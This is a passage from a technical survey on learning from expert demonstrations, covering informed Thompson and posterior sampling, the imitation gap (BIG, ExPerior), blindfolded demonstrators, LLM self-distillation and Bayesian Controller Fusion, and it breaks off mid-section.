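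Part of the product rule's error comes from counting the prior twice. The robot favoured left by 2 to 1 before it saw anything, and both policies include that preference. Dividing their product by the prior, as the derivation of the rule requires, lowers the probability of left from 80 percent to 67 percent.

The rest of the error comes from the independence assumption. If left is best, plans 1 and 2 are equally likely, so the demonstration and the experience each have a probability of 0.5. If they were independent given the best action, their joint probability would be 0.25. It is actually 0.09, because each plan that makes one of them likely makes the other unlikely. If right is best, their joint probability is 0.25. The combined evidence therefore favours right by about 2.8 to 1, although neither source on its own favours either hallway.

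Advise avoids this problem under its own model of the teacher, in which the probability of a label depends only on whether the action is the best one. Labels therefore can't distinguish two worlds that share a best action. A softmax teacher's choices, however, also depend on how much the actions differ in value.

The same difficulty arises when statisticians combine experts' opinions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes it for logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the experts' probabilities after raising each to a power. If an event can happen in two ways, pooling the probabilities for the whole event gives a different answer from pooling each way separately and adding the results. "Left is best" is such an event because it is true under two plans.

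*Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List with showing that multiplying suits opinions based on separate information, while a geometric average suits opinions based on shared information. The porter and the robot have separate information, so multiplying is right, as long as the robot multiplies its beliefs about floor plans before adding up the probabilities of the plans that favour each hallway.

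### Informed Thompson sampling

Hao and colleagues worked out the shared belief for a *bandit*, a task with one state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of K actions, known as arms, and receives a noisy reward. The unknown world is a list θ of the arms' average rewards. The expert has a possibly mistaken version of the list, ϑ, and chooses by softmax:

ϑ ~ Normal(θ, 1/λ²), P(a | ϑ) ∝ exp(β ϑ_a)

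Here λ is the expert's knowledgeability, so the error on each arm has a standard deviation of 1/λ, and β is the expert's deliberateness.

The agent starts with N demonstrations, each recording an arm and the reward it paid. It updates its prior on both:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(a_n | θ) × P(r_n | a_n, θ)

The last factor is the ordinary evidence from a reward, which applies directly only to the arm that produced the reward. The factor before it, the *action likelihood*, is the probability that the expert would have picked this arm if θ were true. It provides evidence about every arm, including those the expert avoided.

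Suppose the porter turns left once and earns 5 points. The robot already knew that left was worth 5, so it learns only from the porter's choice. With β = 0.3, that choice raises the chance that the right hallway is the poor one from 50 to 71 percent. If the robot then tries the right hallway and earns 6 points, with noise that has a standard deviation of 3, that chance falls to 56 percent. β and the noise level determine how much the porter's choice counts relative to the robot's own trip, so nobody has to set that weight separately.

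As written, the formula treats the expert's choices as independent of each other, which is true only if the expert's list is accurate. The practical version of the algorithm allows for an inaccurate list by estimating ϑ along with θ.

After this update, the agent runs ordinary Thompson sampling and keeps updating its belief from the rewards it earns. Hao and colleagues call the whole procedure *informed Thompson sampling*. The demonstrations affect only the starting belief, so the agent can gradually correct the expert's mistakes using its own rewards.

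### How much demonstrations can save

Hao and colleagues measure success by regret, averaged over the worlds the prior allows. Their analysis uses a shortlist U of arms, which depends on the demonstrations and contains the best arm with probability at least 1 − ε. If the shortlist has |U| arms on average, the regret after T choices is at most

√( T |U| (log |U| + ε log(K/ε)) ) + C T ε

where C is the expected gap between the best and worst arms. The first term is roughly the cost of learning which arm on the shortlist is best. The second is the loss when the best arm is missing from it. The agent doesn't need to know the shortlist, which exists only for the proof.

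With 20 arms and 1,000 choices, the bound is about 245 if the shortlist contains every arm. If the demonstrations narrow it to two arms and the best arm is certain to be one of them, the bound falls to 37. But if there is even a 5 percent chance that the best arm is missing, the second term alone can add about 245, which makes the bound no better than it would be without demonstrations.

For the main theorem, the shortlist consists of every arm the expert demonstrated at least once. The chance that it misses the best arm shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, down to a floor of about 3/T. How fast it shrinks depends on λ and β, and the formula includes a penalty for imperfect knowledge of

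exp( β √(2 log(TK)) / λ )

This penalty grows with β. An expert who chooses very carefully from a mistaken ranking of the arms will demonstrate the same wrong arm every time, and may never demonstrate the best one, however many demonstrations they give. Deliberateness therefore helps only if the expert's knowledge is correspondingly good. When β and λ are both high, and λ is large enough relative to β, the main term of the bound goes to zero and the remainder does not grow with T.

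*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) extends this analysis to an expert who compares pairs of options instead of demonstrating them. The same two parameters determine how useful the comparisons are, and regret again stops growing with time if the dataset is very large and comes from a nearly optimal expert.

### What ten demonstrations were worth

The experiments used ten demonstrations from a simulated expert and 1,000 choices by the agent, with results averaged over 100 runs. One bandit had 5 independent arms, and the other had 20 arms whose rewards all depended on the same five unknown numbers, so each reward gave some information about every arm. Neither bandit quite meets the theorem's assumptions, which are that the arms are independent and that there are at least ten of them for 1,000 choices.

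Hao and colleagues compared three agents. The first ignored the demonstrations. The second, which they call partially informed, learned from the demonstrated rewards but assumed the expert picked arms at random. The third also used the action likelihood.

The partially informed agent did only marginally better than the agent without demonstrations, and the expert's quality made almost no difference to its performance. The fully informed agent had much lower regret, and its advantage grew when the expert was more deliberate or more knowledgeable. Most of the value of the ten demonstrations therefore came from the expert's choices. This makes sense because ten rewards add little to the 1,000 the agent will collect anyway, while a good expert's choices can reveal the best arm immediately.

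The informed agent clearly outperformed both other agents even when its model of the expert was wrong, though its performance declined as the error grew. In one test, the expert picked the apparently best arm with a fixed probability and otherwise chose at random. In another, the agent assumed values of β from 1 to 20 when the true value was 10.

An agent can also estimate β from the data. It can roughly estimate the arms' values from the demonstrated rewards, then choose the β that makes the expert's actions most likely. This works poorly for a very deliberate expert, who leaves little data on the arms they don't prefer. The agent can instead treat variety in the expert's choices as a sign of carelessness, but then an expert who alternates between two equally good arms would look careless. Someone has to supply λ from outside, because λ describes a spread and the agent can't estimate a spread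 from a single environment, which has only one true list and one expert's version of it.

### From single choices to whole tasks

In a task with many states, the unknown world includes where each action leads. Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, under the name *informed posterior sampling*. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Posterior Sampling*, did the same for tasks that never restart. For each demonstrated step from state s to state s′, the agent multiplies its belief in world θ by

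P(s′ | s, a, θ) × exp(β Q(s,a;θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s,b;θ))

The first factor comes from the observed outcome, and the second from the expert's choice. Q(s,a;θ) depends on everything that might follow the action, so a porter's turn at one junction is evidence about the whole building beyond it. When the agent later updates on its own steps, it uses only the first factor, because its own choices reflect only what it already believed.

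To act, the agent samples one complete model of the world from its belief, computes the optimal policy for that model, and follows the policy for a while before sampling again. Keeping the same policy for a while lets the agent complete a long sequence of exploratory actions instead of switching plans at every decision.

The regret guarantees depend on the chance ε that the first policy drawn is not the optimal one. Both papers bound ε using the fact that, given the demonstrations, the drawn policy and the optimal policy follow the same distribution. If a method of guessing the optimal policy from the demonstrations is wrong with probability δ, then the drawn policy also differs from the guess with probability δ. The drawn policy and the optimal policy therefore differ from each other with probability at most 2δ, so ε is at most 2δ.

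The guess can simply be the expert's most frequent action in each state. For tasks that never restart, the proof requires the expert to pick the best action at least two thirds of the time. With A actions and a gap of at least Δ between the best action and the rest, this holds if β is at least log(2(A−1))/Δ. For example, with four actions and a gap of 1, a β of about 1.8 is enough. When the two-thirds condition holds, ε falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

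The proof also assumes that the expert knows the true values, that the agent knows β, and that every state has a clear best action. Tang and colleagues further assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out irreversible mistakes, which matter for a robot that could fall down a staircase and break.

### Testing the sequential version

Both papers use an approximation because the exact algorithm was infeasible to run. The agent fits Q-values by minimising the sum of a reward-learning loss, an imitation loss and a term for the prior. The imitation loss measures how poorly a softmax over the Q-values predicts the expert's actions. Before each fit, the agent adds noise to the rewards, weights the demonstrations randomly and shifts the prior at random. The fitted Q-values are an approximate draw from the posterior.

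Tang and colleagues tested this on tasks that require long exploration. RiverSwim is a chain of states with a small reward at one end and a reward about 20 times larger at the other, which an agent reaches only by persisting in one direction. ClusterRing has groups of states in a ring, and the best policy goes all the way round. Grid4Room is a small maze. The table gives total regret after 100,000 steps, averaged over 20 runs. The demonstrations contained five steps for every combination of state and action, or 250 steps in the 25-state version of RiverSwim.

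| Task | No demonstrations | Demonstrations as ordinary experience | Demonstrations with a model of the expert | Stronger explorer, demonstrations as ordinary experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 25 states | 38,600 | 33,500 | 108 | 314 |
| RiverSwim, 100 states | 38,500 | 38,600 | 202 | 4,600 |
| ClusterRing, 100 states | 5,000 | 3,000 | 213 | 2,000 |
| Grid4Room, 20 states | 6,300 | 3,200 | 161 | 70 |

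The first three columns use the same underlying learner, and modelling the expert reduced its regret on the shorter RiverSwim by a factor of more than 300, from 33,500 to 108. The last column shows a different algorithm, IMED-RL, which got the same demonstrations but had no model of the expert. Its regret on the shorter RiverSwim was less than three times the informed agent's, and in the maze it did better than the informed agent. The reduction on the shorter RiverSwim is therefore partly due to how badly the underlying learner explores on its own. On the longer chain and the ring, modelling the expert still made a large difference.

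Wrong assumptions about the expert reduced performance moderately. In Hao and colleagues' restarting task, performance barely changed as long as the assumed β had the right order of magnitude. It dropped when the assumed β was far too low, because the agent ignored the expert's reasons, as the partially informed agent does. Tang and colleagues tested the informed agent in three tasks with four kinds of expert that did not fit its model, and with a mixture of such experts. It beat the same learner without a model of the expert in all 15 comparisons, and beat IMED-RL in nine.

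### An expert whose actions are hidden

Sometimes the agent can see how well things turn out for an expert but not what the expert did. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study this case for bandits. If the expert always takes the best action, an outcome y has probability

P(y | θ) = p(y | θ, a*(θ))

where a*(θ) is the best action in world θ. The agent asks how likely the best action in each world would be to produce what it saw, and loses confidence in worlds where the answer is "not very".

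Suppose the robot can't see the hallways but notices that the porter's parcels always arrive in two minutes. In one possible building, the left hallway takes two minutes and the right takes four. In another, the left takes five and the right takes three. A two-minute delivery fits only the first building, so the robot should turn left, although it has never seen anyone do so. If the second building were instead a mirror image of the first, with the right hallway taking two minutes, a two-minute delivery would fit both, and the robot couldn't work out which way to turn from any number of deliveries.

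The paper expresses this as a bound on regret after T steps:

Regret ≤ C √( T (H − I) )

H is the *entropy* of the best action, which measures the agent's uncertainty about which action is best. I is the *mutual information* between the best action and the expert's outcomes, or how much the outcomes are expected to reduce that uncertainty. With four equally likely candidates, H is 2 bits. If I is 1.5 bits, the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, which halves the bound. In the mirror-image case, I is zero and the bound doesn't change.

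Expert data lowers this entropy bound less than it lowers the shortlist bound. Cutting 20 equally likely arms to two reduces the entropy bound by about half, because C still reflects all 20 arms, but reduces the shortlist bound by 85 percent. Hao and colleagues developed the shortlist bound because earlier analyses based on entropy captured only a small part of the benefit of expert data.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also consider an agent that watches the expert while acting for itself, but can process only one observation per step. It receives its own reward either way, so choosing between the expert's observation and its own affects only what it learns. Under their rule, the agent picks the source that has higher mutual information with the best action. It estimates this by simulating outcomes from its current belief and averaging how much each would change its belief about which action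 is best. An agent that can process both observations should use both.

The experiments used 500 possible worlds with 50 actions each:

- When every world was a reshuffling of the same actions, expert outcomes were useless. An agent that learned only from them never improved, while the rule consistently chose the agent's own data.
- When the worlds differed at random, 2,000 expert outcomes collected in advance gave almost zero regret from the start. Without them, choosing between sources reduced regret by 12 and 8 percent at step 2,000, compared with using either source alone.
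- When the best action in the true world always produced the same outcome, five expert outcomes were enough to eliminate regret in every run.

The third case shows what the method can do when an expert's results almost uniquely identify the true world. The agent's list of 500 possible worlds also always included the true one, which a designer can't usually guarantee.

### Working out whether to trust the expert

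All of this assumes that the outcomes come from the best action. If the expert occasionally makes a mistake, the agent still learns the truth, but more slowly. An adversary can do more damage by mixing in outcomes that would look optimal in some other world. Once these exceed a certain proportion of the outcomes, the agent wrongly becomes confident that it is in that other world and loses reward at a constant rate from then on.

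The remedy is to treat the expert's reliability as another unknown. Suppose the robot thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two buildings. In building 1, deliveries are fast 90 percent of the time through the left hallway and 10 percent through the right. In building 2, they are fast 10 percent of the time through the left hallway and 60 percent through the right. The robot also thinks it equally likely that the porter always takes the better hallway or picks one at random. It then sees a slow delivery.

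| | Reliable porter | Random porter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slow delivery in building 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a slow delivery in building 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

A robot that assumed the porter was reliable would now be 80 percent sure of building 2, but one that considers all four combinations is only 64 percent sure. Its confidence in the porter has also fallen from 50 to 30 percent, because either the building or the porter might have caused the slow delivery. The robot's own trips help separate the two explanations because they depend only on the building.

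Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the agent a more flexible belief that covers every mix of actions the expert might be using. The probability of an outcome is an average over actions, weighted by how often the expert takes each. The agent can't compute the joint belief over worlds and expert policies exactly, so it keeps a large sample of world-policy pairs and reweights them after every outcome.

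One test used an expert who took the best action half the time and otherwise picked at random. In worlds where expert data could be informative, an agent that trusted the expert blindly had persistently high regret, while the agent that modelled the expert learned to rely on its own observations instead.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the agent no longer expects an expert to choose well, because its initial belief about the expert's habits has no connection to its belief about which actions are good. That expectation is why outcomes were so informative even when the agent couldn't see the expert's actions. The softmax model keeps the connection. If the agent also treats β as unknown, as in the practical version of informed posterior sampling, it can trust the expert less while still assuming that experts tend to prefer better actions. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also assume that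 the expert can't fabricate outcomes and never changes policy, so their method doesn't cover an expert who is still learning.

### Teachers who want different things

A shared belief is only appropriate if everyone's evidence concerns the same environment and goal. Two competent drivers heading for different destinations will often take different turns at the same junction, and an agent that assumed they had a common goal would conclude that both were careless.

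Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, keep a separate belief about each teacher's reward and another about the learner's own. All rewards are weighted sums of the same features, which a neural network learns, so the agent can compare them. It then gives each teacher i a share a_i, with the shares summing to one, and chooses them to minimise

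Σ a_i² v_i + ‖ μ − Σ a_i μ_i ‖²

Here μ_i is the agent's best estimate of teacher i's reward weights, v_i is its uncertainty about them, and μ is its estimate for its own task. If two teachers seem to have the same goal but the agent is four times as uncertain about one teacher's weights, that teacher gets 20 percent and the other gets 80. The agent practises on demonstrations in these proportions and gradually replaces the demonstrations with its own experience.

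The formula compares the agent's goal with the average of the teachers' goals, which can be misleading. Two teachers' opposite goals may average out to exactly the agent's goal, although neither teacher has demonstrated anything useful to the agent. If the teachers instead faced different versions of one task, their demonstrations can inform the agent's prior, as in ExPerior. ExPerior is one of the methods for learning from teachers who know more than the agent.

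### The cost of one belief

To update its belief exactly, the agent must solve a planning problem for every world it considers, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed exact updates by using a list of 500 worlds that had no states to plan through. Even a task with 25 states and two actions has 1,200 unknown transition probabilities, unless the designer can rule some out.

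With the approximation, a run of 100,000 steps took Tang and colleagues between a few seconds and a few minutes on ordinary processors. But the regret guarantees apply to the exact algorithm, and the approximate one can fail badly. On a RiverSwim chain with 50 states, reducing the demonstrations from 500 recorded steps to 100 raised the regret from about 250 to 42,800, which is worse than the 38,600 of an agent with no demonstrations. The result was almost identical in all 20 runs, which suggests that the agent collected almost no reward, not even the small one nearby. With 200 recorded steps, regret averaged about 4,500 with a margin of error of 6,100, and with 300 steps it was about 200.

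How the demonstrations were sampled also mattered. On the same chain, Tang and colleagues combined data from three imperfect experts. When they took an unbroken stretch from each expert, the informed agent's regret was about 5,100. When they drew the same number of steps at random from the combined records, its regret rose to 38,500, as if it had no demonstrations. IMED-RL's regret on the randomly drawn steps was about 1,200, so the data still contained enough information to learn from, and the problem probably lies in the approximate learner. Drawing steps at random made almost no difference in ClusterRing or the maze.

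The tests of informed posterior sampling so far involve simulated experts and tasks with at most 200 states.

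## What if the teacher knew something the learner cannot see?

The methods so far assume that the learner can see everything the teacher's choices depend on. Suppose instead that a notice in the porters' office shows which of two hallways the cleaners have closed that day. The porter reads it and always takes the open hallway. The robot can't read the notice, so it sees the porter go left on half the days and right on the other half, for no apparent reason. The robot should look down a hallway before entering it, but the porter never does this, already knowing which one is open. The porter's optimal policy is therefore a poor one for the robot. The loss from copying such a teacher is called the *imitation gap*.

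*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) explains that the student learns the teacher's policy averaged over the information the student can't see. In one example, a goal lies at one end of a corridor and the student starts in the middle. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only one square ahead, so it learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end. If the ends are ten steps away, a student without memory needs about 240 steps on average to reach the goal. Picking a direction and turning back if the goal isn't there takes 19 on average.

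Cloning fails here because the teacher can see things the learner cannot. In one test from *IGDrivSim* (2024), a driving benchmark, cloning quickly produced an optimal policy when both had the same view, whether full or partial, but failed when only the teacher could see everything.

### The tiger and the treasure

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, by Risto Vuorio and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a variant of a classic puzzle. One of two doors hides gold worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger worth −100. Both arrangements are equally likely. The agent can open a door or listen for the tiger, and it loses 1 point each time it listens. The teacher knows where the tiger is, so in every demonstration the teacher opens the door with the gold without listening.

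An agent that copies these demonstrations opens each door half the time. Each reward arrives one step after the action, so the agent's expected return is γ × (10 − 100)/2 = −45γ, where γ is the discount factor. If listening always reveals the tiger, an agent that listens first and then opens the other door gets γ(10γ − 1). At γ = 0.99, the copier averages about −44.6 points and the listener gets about 8.8. More demonstrations would not help the copier, because none of them would include listening.

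The agent in this problem also never observes a reward, so it can't learn by trial and error that tigers are bad. Vuorio and colleagues propose BIG, a method with three phases.

**Inferring the goal.** The first phase computes a posterior over rewards, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but adds the hidden information θ to the model of the teacher:

P(a | s, θ, ω) ∝ exp(β Q*(s,a; θ, ω))

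Here θ determines where each action leads, and ω lists the unknown weights on known features of the reward, such as being in the room with the gold. The agent infers θ for each demonstration from what happened in it. The teacher's choices then no longer look random, because the teacher opened different doors in different arrangements and they always led to the gold.

One experiment tested what happens when the agent does not infer θ. A teacher could reach a reward by two routes. One carried a one-point penalty, and the other had no penalty but was open only 10 percent of the time. An agent that ignored θ saw the teacher mostly take the route with the penalty. It learned rewards that did not distinguish between the routes, and failed to take the penalty-free one even when it was open. An agent that inferred θ did as well as one trained on the true rewards.

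**Setting the reward for exploration.** The demonstrations still contain no evidence about listening. One reward function that fits them makes listening as bad as meeting the tiger, so the designer has to supply the reward for listening. BIG rescales the inferred rewards to a known range, here −100 to 10, and the designer lists the states where exploring is possible. Each of these states gets a reward of k times the maximum. The designer can put a prior on k, but only the prior's mean affects the policy. The true reward for listening is −1, which corresponds to k = −0.1.

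The third phase, planning, looks for a fully Bayes-optimal policy, which takes into account what the agent could learn by listening. In the experiments, listening gave the right answer 85 percent of the time. Ignoring discounting and the penalty for listening, opening a door after one answer averages −6.5 points, after two matching answers 6.7, and after three matching answers 9.4. If the penalty is 1 point each time, the agent should keep listening until one answer leads by three, which finds the gold 99.5 percent of the time. If the penalty is 20 points, the agent should listen once. If it is above 38.5 points, the agent should open a door at random without listening.

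### What the exploration prior contributes

The experiments showed the same pattern. As the mean of k rose towards 1, the agent listened for longer and found the gold more often, and at exactly 1 it never stopped listening.

Vuorio and colleagues compared BIG with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning without an exploration prior, because most other remedies for the imitation gap need the true reward. In a larger maze, which the agent saw as an image, this baseline began by choosing a door at random. BIG with a suitable prior did about as well as an agent trained on a handwritten reward. Values of k in a middle range worked similarly well, while values outside it made the agent listen too much or too little.

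The baseline lacked information essential to solving the problem. The comparison therefore shows that the exploration prior matters, but not that BIG uses it better than another method would.

BIG also needs a simulator that generates new hidden situations, and it must be given the relevant reward features in advance. In the experiments, it received the exact rule for updating its belief about θ, which a real application would have to approximate. The list of states for exploration is easy to write for two doors, but for a robot in an unfamiliar building, working out which untried actions are safe could be most of the problem. Vuorio and colleagues suggest looking at the behaviour of other agents that were safe but not expert.

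### Turning many teachers into a prior

A learner that does receive rewards can discover the value of untried actions and use demonstrations to decide where to start. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in a method called ExPerior, short for Experts-as-Priors. In their example, a tutor adapts to each student's learning style. If the records leave out the learning style, the tutor seems to treat similar students differently for no reason.

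Suppose 100 porters, each in a different building, turn left 74 times and right 26 times. An agent that treated these turns as evidence about a single building would become almost certain that left is better there. ExPerior instead assumes that each demonstration i has its own hidden context c, and looks for a distribution μ over contexts that makes the whole collection likely:

P(demonstrations | μ) = ∏_i Σ_c μ(c) P(demonstration i | c)

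If the porters take the better hallway 90 percent of the time, and left is better in a fraction q of the buildings, then a fraction 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of their turns should be to the left. Setting this to 0.74 gives q = 0.8. The robot therefore enters a new building 80 percent confident that the left hallway is better, and a few poor trips can reverse that. Statisticians call this way of fitting a prior to data *empirical Bayes*.

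Many priors can fit the same demonstrations. The porters' turns suggest how often left is better, for instance, but not by how much. ExPerior has two ways to choose among these priors. If the designer knows the general shape of the prior, the parametric version fits its parameters. Otherwise, the maximum-entropy version starts with an uninformative prior μ₀ and departs from it as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence, while still fitting the demonstrations. The result has the form

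μ(c) ∝ μ₀(c) exp(Σ_i α_i P(demonstration i | c))

where the weights α_i come from an optimisation problem. Contexts that would make the demonstrations likely get more probability. The agent then uses Thompson sampling with this prior and updates its belief from the rewards it receives.

### How much the prior helps

The first tests used ten-armed bandits, with 1,000 demonstrations and 1,500 choices by the agent. Balazadeh and colleagues grouped the bandits by the entropy of the best arm, which is low when the same arm is best in nearly every context and high when the best arm varies widely. The table shows average regret.

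| Method | Low entropy | Medium entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPerior, parametric with the correct shape | 0.7 | 6.8 | 24.5 |
| ExPerior, maximum entropy | 11.6 | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| ExPerior, parametric with a normal prior | 546.5 | 492.5 | 461.8 |
| Thompson sampling with the true prior | 0.9 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| The same, with approximate sampling | 11.0 | 21.2 | 39.9 |

The parametric version did about as well as an agent that knew the true prior, but it did very badly when it assumed a prior of the wrong shape. The maximum-entropy version doesn't need to know the prior's shape. It had higher regret mainly because it has to sample approximately, as the last row shows.

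With the correct shape, the parametric version also beat behavioural cloning, two online learners that ignored the demonstrations, and a version of ExPLORe. The online learners performed similarly at every entropy level. ExPLORe is a mixed method that assigns optimistic rewards to demonstrated actions. At medium and high entropy, it did worse than an otherwise similar learner without demonstrations, possibly because its optimistic rewards were misplaced when the experts disagreed.

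ExPerior's regret rose almost in proportion to the entropy of the best arm, which for perfect experts is also the entropy of their choices. The entropy bound for a single task grows only with the square root of that entropy. To investigate, Balazadeh and colleagues analysed a simpler algorithm that tries arms in proportion to how often the experts chose them and drops any arm that is clearly worse than another. The bound on its regret is zero if all experts chose the same arm, and with two arms it grows roughly in proportion to entropy. But when experts spread their choices evenly over K arms, the bound is K times the standard bound for learning without experts. No proof yet covers ExPerior itself.

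Both versions assume a known β for the teachers. With perfect teachers, the parametric version's average regret stayed between 8.5 and 11.2 for assumed β values from 0.1 to 10. The maximum-entropy version was more sensitive to this assumption. Its regret rose from about 38 at an assumed β of 10 to 52 at 0.1, roughly the same as when the teachers chose at random.

*Deep Sea* is a 30×30 grid where the agent moves down one row at each step and has to reach a goal in the bottom row. The demonstrators knew which column the goal was in, but the learner did not. ExPerior collected more reward than both ExPLORe and a learner without demonstrations in all four versions of the task. Its advantage over the learner without demonstrations shrank as the number of possible goal columns grew.

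The results were less clear in *Frozen Lake*, a 5×5 grid with one patch of weak ice that only the teacher could see. The learner lost 2 points for each step and 100 for stepping on the weak ice, and gained 20 for reaching the goal. The table shows the average reward after training on demonstrations from teachers with β = 1.

| Possible locations of the weak ice | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
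| ExPerior, maximum entropy | 11.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| ExPerior, parametric | 12.0 | 2.1 | 5.4 | −4.3 |
| ExPLORe | −30.7 | −10.6 | −13.0 | 6.0 |
| No demonstrations | −14.4 | −20.6 | −20.4 | −23.3 |
| Optimal | 12.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With nine locations, ExPLORe did at least as well as ExPerior at all four levels of teacher reliability tested. When the teachers were nearly random, ExPLORe scored 6.0, while both versions of ExPerior scored about −23. The weak ice also moved at the start of every episode, so the agent couldn't learn its location from earlier episodes. The game therefore tests finding a generally safe route more than refining a belief about one hidden context.

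### Which method would listen for the tiger?

In BIG, the designer sets how readily the agent explores, while ExPerior gets its prior from data and corrects it with rewards. But a good prior is not enough for good exploration. In the tiger problem, the best action is to open a door whichever door the tiger is behind, so an agent using ExPerior with Thompson sampling would never listen for the tiger.

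If the tiger stays in place for ten rounds, this agent averages −45 points in the first round. It then knows where the tiger is and earns 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 45. An agent with perfect hearing that listens once at the start gets 99. If the tiger moves every round, the first agent averages −45 per round. However, Balazadeh and colleagues note that any Bayesian decision method can use ExPerior's prior, so an agent could combine it with planning that accounts for the value of information.

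The two methods also restrict the hidden information in opposite ways. In BIG, the hidden information can change where actions lead but not what the teacher wants. In the version of ExPerior for tasks with many states, it can change the rewards but not where actions lead. Neither model fits a robot that lacks both the floor plan and the delivery address.

### When copying an informed teacher is safe

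Much hidden information is easier to recover than the tiger's location. A car with a camera can learn from a simulated driver who knows the exact layout of the scene, because the camera image shows most of that layout. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) draws from such cases in robotics the general rule that a teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its own observations, and harmful if the student has to assume it.

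*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) defines the *decodability error* as the average probability that the student's best guess about the hidden state is wrong. If the total reward is at most 1, a student that samples a hidden state from its beliefs and acts as the teacher would in that state loses at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. With an error of 0.1 percent at each of 100 steps, the loss is at most 0.2. In the tiger problem, the error is 50 percent at the first step alone, so the bound does not rule out losing all the reward.

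They also compared copying the teacher with reinforcement learning from the student's own observations in three simulated walking tasks. Copying became less competitive as they added random noise to the motors, which makes the hidden state harder to predict. Training the teacher with added noise could make it better to copy, even for a student that would face less noise.

### Hiding information from the teacher

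Another way to get demonstrations of exploration is to make the teacher explore. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from human demonstrators but showed it to the student in the training recordings. In their analysis, the part of the error that comes from facing new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I is how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving I has the same effect on this term as doubling m.

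In one experiment, people steered a robot arm to fit pegs into holes while a mask hid the shape of the hole, so they had to search for the right position and angle. After training on their demonstrations with two shapes, the robot inserted two new shapes 100 and 96 percent of the time. When the demonstrators could see the hole, it succeeded only 20 and 17 percent of the time. In a maze game, blindfolded players took an average of 52 steps instead of 29, and agents trained to imitate them did better on new mazes. An agent trained on enough ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps still did poorly, so the longer recordings don't explain the difference.

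A blindfold can also hide too much. When the experimenters obscured the demonstrators' view with heavy visual noise instead of the mask, the demonstrators succeeded only 58 percent of the time, and the robot inserted one new shape 21 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. Each task needs its own blindfold, and Zisselman and colleagues leave open how to find the right amount of information to hide.

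### Language models that have seen the answer

The imitation gap also affects language models trained by *self-distillation*. The teacher and student start as the same model, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as the solution to a maths problem. Training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the best the student can do is match the teacher's probabilities averaged over the hidden information. The remaining training loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's next word and the hidden information. In the tiger problem, the teacher's choice of door reveals one bit about the tiger's location, so copying the teacher cannot reduce the loss below one bit.

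A teacher that has seen the solution also has little need to check its reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait" and "maybe" in a model's answers. The model averaged 183 per answer when it worked alone and 9 when it had the full solution. They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8 percent. The copy trained on unaided answers scored 51.0, and the copy trained on answers written with the solution scored 20.2. The answers written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so this comparison can't show whether the lower score came from the loss of doubt or the loss of other reasoning.

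Hossain and colleagues therefore apply the teacher's guidance only to attempts that reach a correct answer, where its extra information matters less. When the smallest model continued from partway through a failed attempt, it recovered 77 percent of the time with the solution and 37 percent without it. For successful attempts, the figures were 99 and 95 percent. Across three model sizes, their method improved average scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points, while the gain from standard self-distillation fell from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest. However, Robert and Qader describe another study that found distillation most useful on failed attempts. The student has the most to learn from the teacher on those attempts, but the teacher also relies most then on information the student will not have.

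## How are the two policies combined in robots and large neural networks?

A learner that receives rewards as well as a teacher's guidance has to weigh the two against each other, whereas a student in self-distillation only has to match its teacher. The original product rule combines them only for short lists of actions in states the agent visits repeatedly. It therefore doesn't suit a robot whose speed can take any value, or a language model that constantly processes new sentences. Designers have adapted the idea by multiplying continuous distributions, penalising the learner for departing from an imitated policy, or letting the teacher and learner take turns, with the choice of who acts also learned.

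### Multiplying two bell curves

*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) combines a learned policy with a hand-written robot controller, which takes the teacher's place. The controller encodes what engineers know about the task and is reliable but not optimal.

Each source describes its choice as a Gaussian distribution, in which the mean is the recommended action and the variance shows how unsure the source is. The product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian. If the controller has mean m₁ and variance v₁, and the learned policy has m₂ and v₂, the result is

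m = (m₁v₂ + m₂v₁) / (v₁ + v₂), v = v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

Each source's weight is proportional to its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the controller outputs a speed of 0.2 with variance 0.01, and the policy outputs 0.8 with variance 0.09. The controller is nine times as precise, so it gets 90 percent of the weight. The fused speed is 0.26, with variance 0.009. If training later reduces the policy's variance to 0.001, the fused speed rises to about 0.75.

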